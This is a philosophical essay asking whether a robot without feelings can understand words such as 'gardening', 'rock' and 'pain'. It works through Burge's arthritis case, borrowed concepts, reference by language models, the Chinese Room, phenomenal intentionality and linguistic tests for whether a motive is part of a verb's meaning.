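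In 1979 Tyler Burge added the case of a patient who tells his doctor that he has arthritis in his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis occurs only in joints, and the patient accepts the correction. Burge held that the patient had the concept of arthritis all along but had a false belief about the disease. Someone might say instead that he had a private concept, "tharthritis", which covers joints and thighs.

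Derek Ball (2009), in *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts*, repeats Burge's reasons for rejecting this alternative. If the patient had only the private concept, he and the doctor could not agree that he has arthritis in his ankles, because they would be thinking of different diseases. And when the doctor corrected him, he ought to complain that he had been right and she was quibbling about words, but in fact he thinks he was wrong.

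Ball distinguishes a concept from a conception, which is the set of beliefs that goes with the concept. A person can have a concept and still have a very poor conception.

Burge's reasons also give us reason to think that the robot can at least believe that the woman on the street is gardening. When the robot and a neighbour both say that she is, they surely agree. If the neighbour protests that the robot has left out how lovely it is to be outside with one's hands in the soil, the robot will accept that there is more to gardening than it can tell from its own case, rather than answer that it was talking about some other activity.

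### Borrowing words for experiences

Ball and Michael Tye argued separately in 2009 that people can borrow even concepts of experiences. On their view, Mary can acquire the concept of what it is like to see red before she leaves her room, by talking to people outside. Torin Alter explains in *Tye's new take on the puzzles of consciousness* that the "experts" in Tye's version are people who have seen colours and need not be scientists.

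Ball models his arguments on Burge's. Once Mary is out, she can truthfully say that she used to wonder what it was like to see red, and that now she knows. This makes sense only if she now knows the very thing she used to wonder about, so she must be using the same concept both times. If she had gained a new concept, she would also have gained a huge number of new beliefs, including the belief that what it is like to see red is not a number, which would hardly surprise her.

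He extends the argument to a version of Mary who has never felt pain, and he notes that some people think nausea is a kind of pain. These people are mistaken about pain, but they must have the concept of pain to be mistaken about it.

If Ball and Tye are right, the Phenomenal Concept Requirement is false and Anderson's argument fails at its first step. The robot could get the concept of pleasure from people who feel it, and could then have the concept of gardening, whatever feelings that concept included. Robinson would also have less reason to make an exception for "pain".

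*Anti-individualism and phenomenal content* (2020) defends a position in between. It allows that people can defer to others about concepts of experience, but only if they have had suitable experiences themselves. Burge's patient is right about most things to do with arthritis, and his willingness to accept correction makes up for his mistakes. Someone who has often seen red but sometimes mistakes an orange patch for red is in much the same position. Mary isn't, because she has never seen red. She may have only the idea of whatever other people call red.

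On this view, the robot understands "pleasure" as poorly as Mary understands "red", but it understands "gardening" very well. It makes fewer mistakes about gardening than Burge's patient makes about arthritis. If a feeling is only one of many parts of the concept, the robot has mastered the others and needs to rely on other people only for that one. People routinely rely on each other in this way for other parts of a concept. Someone who can't tell beech from hornbeam can still believe that the beech hedge needs cutting, and can cut it.

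### Whether a machine can borrow

Putnam could rely on tree experts because he shared a language with them. It is less obvious that a machine belongs to a community of speakers. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) consider whether language models trained only on text do. They compare two ways the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" might appear. Ants might happen to trace it in the sand, in which case it would mean nothing. Or a student called Luke might text it to a friend after reading it in a very short article.

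Suppose Luke says that the mathematician Giuseppe Peano proved a theorem that Kurt Gödel actually proved, and Luke knows nothing else about Peano. His claim is false, but it is still about Peano, because he learned the name from other people whose use of it goes back to Peano himself. The words in the text that a language model learns from have the same kind of history, so the model's lack of contact with the world need not stop its words from referring to things.

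Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have shown that language models belong to a speech community. They allow that a speaker may need some intention to use a word as the community does, though it could be as slight and unspoken as a small child's. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and has learned to write using a text screen, his only source of knowledge about the world. Most people would presumably say Izzy can refer to Peano.

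Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that the intention is essential and that language models don't have it. They cite Saul Kripke, who said that if he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he would no longer be using it for the emperor. To borrow a name, a speaker must intend to use it for whatever the previous speaker used it for. Their other example is a person who says a bat is stuck in the window, who may mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, depending on what she intends. If a language model produces the sentence, Hattiangadi and Schoubye say, nothing determines which it means, and readers supply a meaning as they would for the ants.

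Some researchers take positions in between. Mandelkern and Linzen report that Patrick Butlin accepts that the words of chatbots refer, but not those of bare language models. They also report that Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald put language models outside the speech community but think the models' words refer anyway, because the models are sensitive to whether the text they learn from is intelligible.

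The case for understanding is stronger for the robot gardener than for a model trained on text. If it says that there is a bat in the greenhouse window and goes to fetch a box and thick gloves, it means the animal. It also accepts correction, and stops calling patio-laying gardening when a neighbour tells it that this is landscaping. This looks very much like deferring to other speakers, and people are already comfortable describing machines in such terms, as when they say that a robotic arm intends to pick up a cup.

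A defender of Anderson's weaker claim can't object that real intentions require consciousness, because that claim allows that the robot has genuine thoughts. The objection is open to someone who holds the stronger claim, or who thinks that nothing is about anything without consciousness.

Reference is also much easier to achieve than understanding. Luke refers to Peano despite knowing almost nothing about him. So if the robot's word "gardening" refers to gardening, we know what the robot is talking about but not how well it understands gardening.

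### Having a concept and mastering it

Chalmers and others used this gap to suggest a reply to Ball. In her room, Mary may have the concept of red only partially or by deference, and full possession may require having seen red. Ball answers with Lonely Mary, who has worked out all the science by herself and has nobody to defer to. She can decide to use a word for whatever it is like to be in a certain brain state, and she then has her own concept of the experience. Ball also finds it strange that Mary could have the concept and yet be unable to learn the missing fact by being told it, since Burge's patient could learn what he was missing from his doctor.

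Alter argues in *Social Externalism and the Knowledge Argument* that even if people can borrow concepts of colour experience, Jackson's argument about Mary needs only modest changes. Ball replies in *Consciousness and Conceptual Mastery* that Alter relies on a notion of mastering a concept, and that no appeal to mastery will make the argument work.

Anderson's weaker claim requires only that a person can have a concept without having mastered it. Putnam's elm example makes this plausible, because he had the concept of an elm even though a forester understood much better what an elm is. Anderson, who already spoke of "full mastery" in the case of bats, could restate the Requirement as a condition on mastery, so that nobody masters the concept of an experience without having had that experience or something like it. The robot would then believe, and even know, that the woman on the street is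 gardening, but it would not have mastered the concept of gardening.

But the robot shows all the ordinary signs of having mastered the word "gardening". In Putnam's example, the expert is the person who can tell the trees apart, and everyone else relies on her. Suppose the robot has worked on the same street for ten years. Neighbours ask it to settle arguments about whether keeping moss in a jar is gardening, and their children learned the word by following it around as it worked. It would be odd to say that the neighbours and their children have mastered the word and the robot hasn't. The robot would have to defer to people who enjoy gardening about how that feels, but so would the neighbours who have never enjoyed it and pay the robot to do their gardens.

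## The case that nothing is understood without consciousness or feeling

The robot gardener's spade hits a rock. The robot levers the rock out and says, "Another rock." Robinson would say that it understands the word "rock", and Anderson's weaker claim allows this too, since what a rock is doesn't depend on human motives. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists would disagree with both. They think that a system without consciousness, or without feeling, understands nothing it says, whether the word is "rock" or "gardening".

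### Knowing what one is thinking about

Horgan and Tienson (2002) rejected a common view in the philosophy of mind, that how a mental state feels has nothing to do with what it is about. On that view, an itch has a feel but isn't about anything, and a belief about rocks is about rocks whatever it feels like. With George Graham, they later defined a state as phenomenally intentional when its conscious character alone determines what it is about. A gardener who is thinking about rocks can tell that she is without watching her own behaviour.

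Anderson divides the standard view into two claims. The first is that if a thinker is consciously aware that a state has a certain content, it has that content. The second is that if she isn't aware of this and couldn't become aware of it, the state doesn't have that content. Both claims concern content that a state has in its own right. A road sign has content only because people gave it some, and on the standard view the same is true of the robot's word "rock".

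The main argument for the view is that only consciousness could give thoughts their meaning. Woodward argues that causal relations alone cannot make one thing be about another, and that theories based on functional role fail to explain why our thoughts have definite contents. W. V. Quine illustrated the problem of definite content in 1960 with a linguist who hears people shout "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached rabbit part", because every rabbit has undetached parts. In the same way, the robot's internal state for rocks occurs whenever there are rocks, and so whenever there are undetached parts of rocks. The gardener, however, seems to know whether she is thinking of rocks or of their undetached parts.

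Andrew Bailey and Bradley Richards (2013) object that if conscious character determined content, the two would have to vary together in a certain way, and that nobody has shown that they do. A well-known difficulty is Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, an imaginary planet whose lakes are filled with a different liquid that looks and tastes exactly like water. A thought about water on Earth and its counterpart on Twin Earth would feel the same but be about different liquids. Anderson notes that defenders of phenomenal intentionality let a thinker's surroundings help determine the specific content of a thought, provided the thinker has a conscious mind. That concession is sensible, but it means conscious character doesn't always determine content alone.

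### The Chinese Room and the robot

Searle imagined himself in a room in *Minds Brains Programs* (1980), answering questions in Chinese by following rules and questions in English in the ordinary way. Nobody outside could tell that he understands only the English. He later wrote in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that the argument rests on the point that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. A program consists of rules for handling symbols by their form, so running it doesn't guarantee that the symbols mean anything to the person or machine running it.

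Anderson calls the Chinese Room "more of a Rorschach Test" than a genuine argument. He thinks readers drawn to functionalism take "understand" to mean a connection to appropriate action, while those drawn to phenomenal intentionality take it to mean a connection to sensation and feeling, so each group finds its own answer obvious.

This diagnosis fits robots better than it fits the room. The man in the room also can't connect the Chinese symbols to appropriate action, which is why Robinson, a functionalist, agreed with Searle about him. The robot gardener can connect words to action but not to feeling, so the two groups of readers should disagree about it.

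Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, accepts Searle's argument about chatbots but explains why it doesn't apply to robots. Searle can run a chatbot's program himself, because a program is the same whatever runs it. He can't become a robot this way, because sensing and moving are not just computation. Anyone who thinks the robot gardener understands nothing therefore needs another argument.

### Thoughts that matter to the thinker

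Anderson builds an argument from Robinson's interlocutor, who said that without feelings there would be no real point for a machine in doing anything. Anderson extends this to believing. Frp has no felt desire to believe what is true, so it doesn't matter to Frp whether its "beliefs" are true or false. We can still predict Frp's behaviour by talking about beliefs and desires, but on this view there is nobody to have them, as there would be if Frp longed to know the truth and took pleasure in what it found out.

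Anderson calls the resulting theory valence phenomenal intentionality. He defines a content as mattering to an agent when the agent has valent experiences that respond to the states carrying it. In one version of the theory, having things matter is necessary for genuine thoughts, and in another it is sufficient. Neither version requires every thought to matter. A person who notices a grey van and immediately forgets it has still had a thought about a van, as long as other things matter to her.

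To test the theory, Anderson invents two creatures, one with valent experience but no conscious awareness of what it is thinking, and the other with conscious awareness but no valent experience. Comparing people with robots wouldn't test it, because people have both and robots presumably have neither.

Avalcogniphen, or Aval for short, is consciously aware of what it sees and believes, but nothing ever feels good or bad to it. A passive Aval only observes. It stays where someone puts it and eats if someone feeds it. An active Aval also moves about, driven by control mechanisms like a robot's. In a garden, an active Aval would see greenfly on the roses, know they would spoil the buds, and spray the insects without minding whether the spray worked.

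Algedon has rich feelings but no conscious awareness of anything it perceives or believes. Anderson suggests imagining it as a cyborg with the parts of a brain that produce feelings, a digital camera for eyes and a computer for thinking. Algedon feels happy when the computer stores a sentence meaning that its dog Scruffy enjoys being its pet, and unhappy when the computer stores the opposite. A camera image of a certain sunset gives it intense aesthetic pleasure, though it has no experience of seeing the sunset.

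The theories give different answers about which creatures have genuine thoughts about the world:

| Theory | Aval | Algedon | Robot gardener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious awareness of content is necessary and sufficient | Yes | No | No |
| Having contents that matter is necessary and sufficient | No | Yes | No |
| Either one is sufficient | Yes | Yes | Not settled |

Defenders of the awareness view object that Aval plainly understands, because it seems contradictory to say that it is consciously aware of what "the buds will spoil" means but doesn't understand those words. Anderson admits that he may end up agreeing, but suggests that Aval, with its diminished mental life, has more in common with a robot than with a normal human being, and that people living among Avals might become careless about interpreting what the Avals said.

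But that would be a fact about the listeners. If an Aval mentions that the shed is on fire, it has told its neighbours so, and they would be unwise to ignore it. Anderson himself says that such carelessness wouldn't exactly show that Avals have no thoughts. It might show that thoughts without feeling are worth less than philosophers had assumed.

Defenders of the awareness view also deny that Algedon has thoughts. They would say that symbols in its computer happen to set off raw feelings. Anderson replies that if we lived among Algedons, we might come to empathise with them and treat them as believers. Perhaps we would, but his definition of mattering seems too generous. Suppose a woman is always a little more cheerful when the air pressure is high, but has never noticed the connection. Her mood responds to something in her body that carries information about the pressure, but air pressure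 doesn't matter to her and her cheerfulness isn't a thought about it. Algedon can do far more with its information, such as talk about it and act on it, but so can the robot gardener.

An example from Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, also counts against the idea that feeling is enough. A person copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without knowing what they mean, though she is conscious and draws each sign on purpose. We can add that she loves the work and is miserable when she smudges a sign, and she still can't read what she copies. The example is consistent with the awareness view, because that view requires awareness of what the signs mean, which the copier lacks.

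Anderson's conclusions are tentative. The boldest is that Algedons have thoughts and Avals don't. He considers it more defensible to say that both do, and that humans have both ways of getting meaning from consciousness. This second conclusion leaves the robot gardener's case open, because even if each of these ways is sufficient for thought, there could be others. He also wonders whether being a thinker is partly a matter of social standing, which a mixed community might grant more readily to Algedons than to Avals.

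### Robby the miner and Sally the gardener

In his 2012 paper, Anderson argued that a machine must be an object of moral concern before it can have beliefs. Most people would first ask whether it has beliefs, and only then whether anyone has duties towards it.

The argument begins with a thought experiment about a mining robot called Robby. John has spent his family's fortune building Robby to dig for a medicinal compound, C1, on a distant planet. Then the market for C1 collapses. Another planet has a valuable solvent, C2, and conditions there happen to make Robby's C1 detector respond to C2. John moves Robby there, and it now digs up C2 while reporting that it has found C1.

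John corrects this with two cheap translation devices. One sits between Robby's language system and its voice and changes "C1" to "C2". The other sits between its microphones and its language system and changes "C2" back to "C1". When Robby's central system produces the sentence "I love mining C1", everyone else hears "I love mining C2", but the central system receives "I love mining C1".

If the devices are parts of Robby, Robby talks about C2 and wants to find it. If they are separate from Robby, Robby still wants C1 and the devices distort what it says. Anderson calls this the composition problem. He thinks functionalists have no principled way to solve it, because the causes and effects are the same wherever we draw the boundary.

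He then tells a similar story about a person. In it, he kidnaps his neighbour Sally and takes her to an alien planet, where her senses malfunction in such a way that she believes she is at home raising flowers, which is what she likes best. In fact she is mining C2, and he secretly puts two translation devices in her brain. If the devices gave Robby a desire for C2, they should also give Sally one, and he could claim to have repaired her connection to the world.

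Anderson finds this outrageous. If Sally discovers the truth after fifty years and protests that she thought she was raising plants, she is right, and by "plants" she means plants. He concludes that the same conscious states determine what her thoughts are about and make it possible to wrong her. Robby has no such states, so its words mean whatever John finds it useful for them to mean.

A functionalist can answer that Sally differs from a simple mining robot in more than her feelings. She remembers roses and earthworms, expects her flowers to have a scent, and will say, once she sees the mine, that someone has deceived her. If Robby is as complex as Sally, it can do the equivalent. Given the shipping records, it would report that it had been collecting a solvent when its goal was to supply a medicine. That report would be good evidence that its goal had concerned C1 all along. If Robby is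 too simple to do this, its simplicity may explain why its words have no definite meaning.

Some functionalists would add that words can gradually change what they refer to after a speaker moves to new surroundings. Anderson objects that any answer to how long this takes would be arbitrary, but saplings differ from trees even though there is no exact day on which one becomes the other. It is harder to say what counts as part of Robby, though feeling doesn't obviously solve that problem either. We can't tell from Sally's pains whether an implant in her brain is part of her.

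Sally's case also doesn't show that thought requires pleasure or pain. Suppose she were an Aval, who didn't enjoy raising flowers and would feel no outrage at the truth. She would still have the conscious impression that she was raising flowers, and it would still be wrong to say she believed she was mining a solvent. Her awareness of what she is thinking seems to settle what she believes, even without pleasure or pain. Anderson says in the same paper that he is undecided about conscious creatures without valence.

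Anderson ends by granting, for the sake of argument, that Robby has beliefs and desires without consciousness. John must still decide whether frustrating Robby's desires matters at all when weighed against making twenty-five people homeless. Anderson expects that we would treat Robby more like a thermostat than a human being, and that its beliefs would be "a hollow victory". That may be so, but it concerns what people owe to a machine, and a robot with no moral claim on anyone could still know that it had dug up a rock.

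### Computers that don't give a damn

The American philosopher John Haugeland thought that the Chinese Room argument attacked a claim nobody had made, that the part of a system that follows the rules would understand Chinese. The hope was that the whole system would. But he still doubted that computers understand language, because they don't give a damn.

*The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes from Lancaster University, recounts one of Haugeland's examples. A friend kept a white rat that followed her around campus. One day a dog frightened it, and it bolted up the inside of her jeans, where she could have squashed it with a step. She had to lower them in public, "very sheepishly", to get it out, and passers-by applauded. German has several words for "sheepish", which variously suggest that someone is simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland argued that a translator could choose the right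 one only by appreciating how embarrassing the incident was, and that this takes a sense of oneself as something that can be embarrassed.

This has not held up as a prediction about what machines could do. Language models now translate such anecdotes well, though nobody set out to give them a sense of shame. Edelson (1986), in *Can a System Be Intelligent if It Never Gives a Damn?*, had already suggested how a machine might manage without emotions of its own. People understand each other's emotions partly by using themselves as models, but a machine could instead contain a model of a human being. The emotions would belong to that model and not to the machine consulting it. *Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?* also questions whether understanding someone's involvement in a situation requires simulating it at all.

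Haugeland later explained the phrase in a way that depends less on feeling. In a 2006 interview (Haugeland and Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*), he uses the example of a scientist. Someone who didn't give a damn about conflicts between theory and observation couldn't be a scientist, because science requires a commitment to resolving them and sometimes a willingness to give up the whole theory. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, reads him as saying that all understanding requires care and responsibility.

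On that reading, whether the robot gardener understands "rock" depends on whether it takes responsibility for being right about rocks. The robot corrects itself when a "rock" turns out to be a potato, but Haugeland would say that this is not enough, because a computer has to run whatever program has the highest priority and can't decide, as a person can, that it ought not to do as it is told. Even if he is right, Anderson's stronger claim doesn't follow, because Haugeland doesn't argue in the interview that taking responsibility requires pleasure or pain.

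A machine can also be given concerns of a sort. Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015), in *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, describe a program that starts with no notion of its own goals. It observes what it does, works out which goals its actions seem to serve, and records how each action contributed to them. Botelho and colleagues call the result "cold" first-person meaning, because the program recognises what is important to its goals without feeling anything. They admit they haven't produced the felt kind. Their program meets the demand that things be important to the system itself, unless importance has to be felt.

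### What it feels like to mean something

Harnad thinks meaning includes both what speakers can do with a sentence and what it feels like to mean it. It feels like something to mean that the cat is on the mat, though the feeling need not be pleasant or unpleasant. He thinks chatbots lack both this feeling and the connection between words and things that comes from sensing and moving. The robot gardener has that connection, and Harnad admits that we have no idea why the connection wouldn't be enough without the feeling. On his blog, in *Feeling, Causing and Explaining*, he says he thinks a robot that could do and say everything a person can, for a lifetime, would also feel. So he might well doubt that the robot gardener could exist as Anderson describes it.

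One objection to making the feeling of understanding part of meaning is that people can have that feeling without understanding anything. Harnad mentions what it feels like to understand a proof or to think one understands it. A student who has misread a proof may feel just as enlightened as one who has followed it, but asking them both to explain the next line reveals the difference. The feeling could still be necessary for understanding, but Harnad doesn't explain why it would be.

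In *Can There Be Meaning Without Conscious Experience?*, Masi (2026) argues that Harnad should have gone further and concluded that a machine must be conscious for its words to have meaning of their own. Masi says that cameras and motors only give a machine more numbers to relate to other numbers. People understand even physics through experience, since they think of mass as resistance to a push and of temperature as warmth or cold. By this reasoning, the machine would understand "rock" no better than "pain", because it has never felt anything hard or heavy.

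The strongest evidence against Masi, which he discusses himself, is perception without reported awareness. In masking experiments, people process the meaning of things they don't report seeing. People with blindsight, who have damage to the part of the brain that first processes vision, can often identify objects they believe they can't see. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) reports that Daniel Dennett and Anders Søgaard deny that understanding requires awareness of understanding, because there are documented cases of unconscious understanding.

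Masi answers that people in these cases may have a form of awareness that they can't report or that they immediately forget. He may be right, but this answer would make his thesis almost impossible to test, since unreported awareness could explain every apparent case of unconscious understanding. The experiments also don't show that a being with no consciousness could understand anything. Their subjects are conscious of a great deal else, and a defender of phenomenal intentionality can say that the subjects' unconscious states get their meaning from their conscious ones.

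Masi also objects to teleosemantics, the theory that a state gets its content from what evolution or learning selected it to do. For example, a state in a frog might be about flies because responding to flies kept the frog's ancestors fed. Masi complains that the theory doesn't explain why meaningful states feel meaningful. Defenders of the theory can agree, because they set out to explain how a state can be about flies and sometimes be wrong about them. Requiring them to explain the feeling too assumes that the feeling is part of meaning, which is the point in dispute.

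Masi expects that an unconscious machine will sooner or later make a glaringly irrational mistake that no conscious being would make. By hypothesis, the robot gardener never makes one, so if it understands nothing, his test won't reveal this.

### If the robot doesn't understand "rock"

If one of these views is right and the robot gardener has no genuine thoughts, then it doesn't understand "gardening", as Anderson's weaker claim implies. But the reason has nothing to do with why people garden, and the robot doesn't understand "rock" or "two" either. The weaker claim would be true of "gardening" but would fail to pick out a special group of words, as it was supposed to. The other half of the claim, that a machine without feeling can have genuine thoughts, would be false.

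Not every defender of phenomenal intentionality has to accept this result, since the basic theory covers only actual thoughts and the robot gardener is imaginary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, relatively few hold the strongest version, that all intentionality is phenomenal. Even if thought required conscious awareness, the weaker claim would still be interesting for Aval, which is aware of what "rock" means but has never enjoyed anything. We could still ask whether Aval understands "gardening". For the robot gardener, that question is worth asking only if the robot can understand "rock" without being conscious at all.

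## Is a motive part of the meaning of gardening?

If the robot gardener can understand "rock" without being conscious, Anderson's weaker claim depends on step 2, that felt motives are part of what "gardening" means. Linguists have tests for whether something is part of a word's meaning.

Anderson doesn't explain how a feeling would become part of the word's meaning. The feeling could be a condition for using the word truly, as pleasure seems to be for "savour". It could belong to the typical case that the word brings to mind, as fear does for running away, though people can also run away without fear. It could be emotional colouring, which makes "cur" nastier than "dog" even when both describe the same animal. Or it could be something people know about the activity, just as they know that cups often come with saucers.

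If nobody could count as gardening without pleasure or the hope of it, step 2 would be correct. If pleasure belongs only to the typical case, step 2 is correct provided that typical cases are part of meaning, which linguists dispute. If pleasure is only part of the word's colouring, that would help Anderson very little, because colouring expresses the speaker's feelings and his claim concerns the gardener's. Someone who says that her father is pottering in the garden sounds fonder of him than someone who says he is grubbing about in the dirt, but both could be describing the same enjoyable afternoon. If the link with pleasure is only general knowledge, it wouldn't help Anderson at all, since the robot already knows that most people enjoy gardening.

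### She gardens for wages and hates it

The linguists Levin and Rappaport Hovav (2011), in *Conceptual Categories and Linguistic Categories I*, count as a verb's meaning only what holds in every use of it. In their example, a train would have hurtled across a ravine if a flagman had not stopped it short of a collapsed bridge. A reader might picture more than forty things about the accident, including metal, darkness, fear and pain. But a newspaper can also report that an asteroid will hurtle past Earth, and an asteroid has no wheels or passengers. The meaning of "hurtle" is therefore what the train and the asteroid have in common, such as moving on a ballistic path, and does not include the passengers' fear.

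One way to apply this standard is to use the word and deny the feeling in the same sentence. If the word is true only when the feeling is present, the sentence should be a contradiction. This test detects some states of mind. A driver who hits and kills a deer hasn't murdered it, because murder requires an intention to kill. Levin and Rappaport Hovav found a film summary in which a woman is "accidentally murdered", but even there the murderer meant to kill her friend.

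"She gardens for wages and hates it" contains no contradiction. Most people who hear that Kelly spent Sunday gardening would assume she likes it, just as they would assume a table is dry after hearing that she wiped it with a tea towel. In both cases the speaker can add that the assumption is wrong.

A defender of Anderson could say that this tests the wrong person's feelings. The woman who hates gardening works for people who enjoy their roses, and without such people there would be no wages. So we need a case in which nobody enjoys it. Imagine a colony whose charter requires every household to keep a flower bed. The colonists sow, water and weed to avoid a fine, and no one there has ever liked a flower. We would naturally say that they do a lot of gardening and enjoy none of it. The fine gives them a motive, and perhaps they dread it. But then dread of a fine would have to be part of the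 meaning of "gardening" too, along with every other feeling that has ever led someone to garden.

The same test gives different results for other words. The verdicts below rest on one speaker's ear, and some readers will disagree about "playing".

| Word | A sentence that denies the feeling | Contradictory? | What the word depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeding | He's weeding, and he couldn't care less about the garden. | No | An aim, removing unwanted plants |
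| Making dinner | She's making dinner, though she hates cooking and isn't hungry. | No | An aim, producing a meal |
| Gardening | She gardens for wages and hates it. | No | An aim, roughly tending plants and their ground |
| Strolling | Sick with fear, he strolled past the guard. | No | An unhurried manner |
| Celebrating | They celebrated the manager's birthday, and nobody was glad. | No | Outward signs of gladness |
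| Playing (of children) | They're playing, but none of them is enjoying it. | Slightly odd | Usually, doing something for its own sake |
| Mourning | He's mourning her, but he isn't sad that she died. | Yes, unless it refers to black clothes and ceremonies | Grief |
| Savouring | She savoured the soup without enjoying it. | Yes | Pleasure |

The word "strolling" suggests caution about treating a motive as part of a word's meaning. Dictionaries define it as slow, relaxed walking, and some add that people do it for pleasure. But a frightened man can stroll past a guard to avoid trouble. The word describes how he walks, and he can walk that way without feeling relaxed.

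The meaning of "weeding" depends heavily on a motive. A child who pulls up everything green isn't weeding, or is doing it very badly, because weeding means removing the plants that somebody doesn't want. The robot can do this as long as it has a functional desire to keep the carrots and remove the groundsel, and nothing in the test shows that it must feel that desire.

"Savouring" and "mourning" are better examples for Anderson than his own. Both are words for things people do, and both seem to require a feeling. If the Phenomenal Concept Requirement is correct, a machine that feels nothing doesn't fully understand them, even if it can tell when someone is savouring food. Other languages have such words too. In *Meaning, Life and Culture* (Bromhead and Ye, 2020), Anna Gladkova analyses the Russian verb *nagljadet'sja*, which means to look at something until one is completely satisfied. So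 feelings are part of the meaning of some action words, as Anderson suspected.

Languages can differ in which words include a feeling as part of their meaning. According to Levin and Rappaport Hovav, the Dutch verb for blushing, *blozen*, includes the emotional reaction, whereas the Italian *arrossire* literally means "become red". A machine without feelings might therefore understand the Italian word better than the Dutch one, even when both describe the same face.

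### A paraphrase in simple words

The theory of meaning most favourable to Anderson is the Natural Semantic Metalanguage, which the linguist Anna Wierzbicka developed with Cliff Goddard and others. They paraphrase words using about sixty-five simple ones, such as "someone", "do", "want", "feel", "good" and "because". They believe that every language can express these and that nobody can define them in simpler terms.

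Wierzbicka holds that a prototype can be "part of the semantic invariant itself", so she rejects the usual choice between a word's fixed meaning and its typical case. Her paraphrases include the typical case by using words like "often". If the meaning of "gardening" included the clause that people often do this because they want to feel something good, the woman who hates gardening would not be a counterexample, since "often" allows for exceptions. Michaelis (2003), in *NSM and cognitive-functional models of grammar*, counts it as a strength of the approach that it can explain why some examples seem more typical than others without making category boundaries fuzzy.

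Goddard uses a four-part template for verbs of physical activity. One part describes the typical situation, including what the person has in mind, which he considers pivotal. A shortened version of his analysis of "climb", from Bromhead and Ye's collection, appears below. The version of "garden" beside it is a new sketch on the same template, not a published analysis.

| Part of the template | "Climb" (Goddard, shortened) | "Garden" (new sketch) |
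|---|---|---|
| Basic frame | Someone does something in a place for some time, and so moves there at will. | Someone does some things, for some time, to the ground and the plants in a place. |
| Typical situation | There is something big, such as a tree. Shortly before, the person thinks: I am far from the top, I want to be there, I can't get there without using my body, and something bad can happen to my body. | Before this, the person thinks: I want some plants to live here, I don't want other plants here, and it can be like this if I do some things. *Possible extra line:* when it is like this, I can feel something good because of it. |
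| How it happens | Hands and parts of the legs touch the thing. A hand moves higher, then a leg, then the body, many times over. | The person does many small things with the hands, often with tools, and does them again on other days. |
| Possible result | The person can be at the top, as they wanted. | These plants can live in this place, as the person wanted. |

Goddard's analysis of "climb" includes a motive, a wish to be at the top, but doesn't use the word "feel". Wierzbicka and Goddard list "want" and "feel" as separate basic words, so a paraphrase can include a motive without a feeling, at least if wanting isn't itself a kind of feeling. Likewise, the sketch of "garden" would be complete without its extra line.

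Wierzbicka did include a feeling in her analysis of "games", which Annabelle Mooney discusses in the same collection. She defines games partly as things people do "because they want to feel something good". This analysis describes kinds of activity rather than individual players, so a footballer who dreads matches is still playing a game. If "gardening" works like "games", the extra line belongs in its meaning, and the colonists with their compulsory flower beds are still gardening, much as someone ordered to play chess is still playing a game.

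To decide such questions, Goddard looks for traces of the typical situation in how people use the word, rather than relying only on what comes to mind. Take "climb". A toddler can climb a small stepladder because the top is far away for a toddler. "Climbing the stairs" suits a frail person going up one flight, or a fit person going up three or four. If a train sped up a mountain, "The train climbed the mountain" would describe it badly, because climbing is normally slow and steady. These uses make sense if effort and caution are part of the word's meaning.

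Two extended uses of "gardening" keep the patient tidying of a patch of ground but show no similar traces of pleasure. Cricketers call it gardening when a batsman prods down bumps in the pitch with his bat, and rock climbers use the word for pulling moss and loose earth out of a crack. This is weak evidence that pleasure is not part of the word's meaning, because extended uses always leave something out. For example, "climb" leaves out the use of hands when we say that a snail climbs a wall.

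The best evidence that a motive is part of the meaning may be "gardening leave", the British term for sending an employee home on full pay during a notice period. The joke depends on the idea that people garden when they have nothing they need to do, which links gardening to leisure, and leisure is close to pleasure. But a machine without feelings would also get the joke if it knew that retired people often garden.

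If the extra line does belong in the paraphrase, Anderson has a good argument. On Wierzbicka's theory, nobody can explain "feel" to the robot in simpler words, because there are none. So if only creatures with feelings can grasp "feel", the robot is missing part of the meaning of "gardening" and of every other word whose paraphrase contains "feel". But the claim that only creatures with feelings can grasp "feel" is a version of the Phenomenal Concept Requirement, and the paraphrases don't establish it. They record that people feel something good, which the robot knows, but not how it feels.

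### How much belongs in a definition

Critics complain that Wierzbicka and Goddard put too much into meanings. Wierzbicka's 1984 definition of "cup" runs to about 830 words and covers saucers, matching sets, the thickness of the china and people sitting at a table to drink. Keith Allan, another contributor to Bromhead and Ye's collection, objects that people can also drink from a cup in bed, and that coming in sets is no more part of the meaning than coming in different colours. Goddard's later definition is shorter, but Allan thinks it still includes irrelevant details and omits some essential ones. Allan's own definition is one short paragraph, but it still mentions a saucer.

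Allan's objection applies directly to the extra line in "garden". Pleasure may be to gardening what a saucer is to a cup, something that everyone knows usually comes with it but that doesn't affect what it is.

How serious this objection is depends on what a definition is for. Allan quotes the linguist Alan Cruse, who wrote that a dictionary need only identify a concept, not specify it fully. Wierzbicka wants a definition to be a faithful "portrait" of the concept. By Cruse's standard, the robot can leave pleasure out, since its definition already picks out every case of gardening. Wierzbicka's standard is closer to Anderson's view that picking out every case isn't enough. But a faithful portrait can still include details that aren't part of the concept. Allan shares Wierzbicka's aim of capturing what a word means and not just what it applies to, but he thinks her definitions include too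 much.

The template is also open to revision. Goddard and Wierzbicka (2009), in *Contrastive semantics of physical activity verbs*, used a six-part template to analyse nine verbs of cutting and chopping in English, Polish and Japanese, while Goddard's analysis of "climb" uses four parts. Such changes are normal in research, but they mean that the template's slot for motives is a proposal about verbs, so it can't serve as independent evidence that motives are part of their meaning.

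### Whether the lobster rolls are tasty

Some English words do suggest that the speaker has had a particular experience. The philosopher Dilip Ninan (2014) points out that someone who calls lobster rolls tasty suggests that she has tasted them, and so does someone who says they aren't tasty. It sounds very odd for either speaker to add "but I've never tasted them". Ordinary suggestions are easier to take back. If a man says that there is a petrol station round the corner, he suggests that it is open, but he can add that it's closed.

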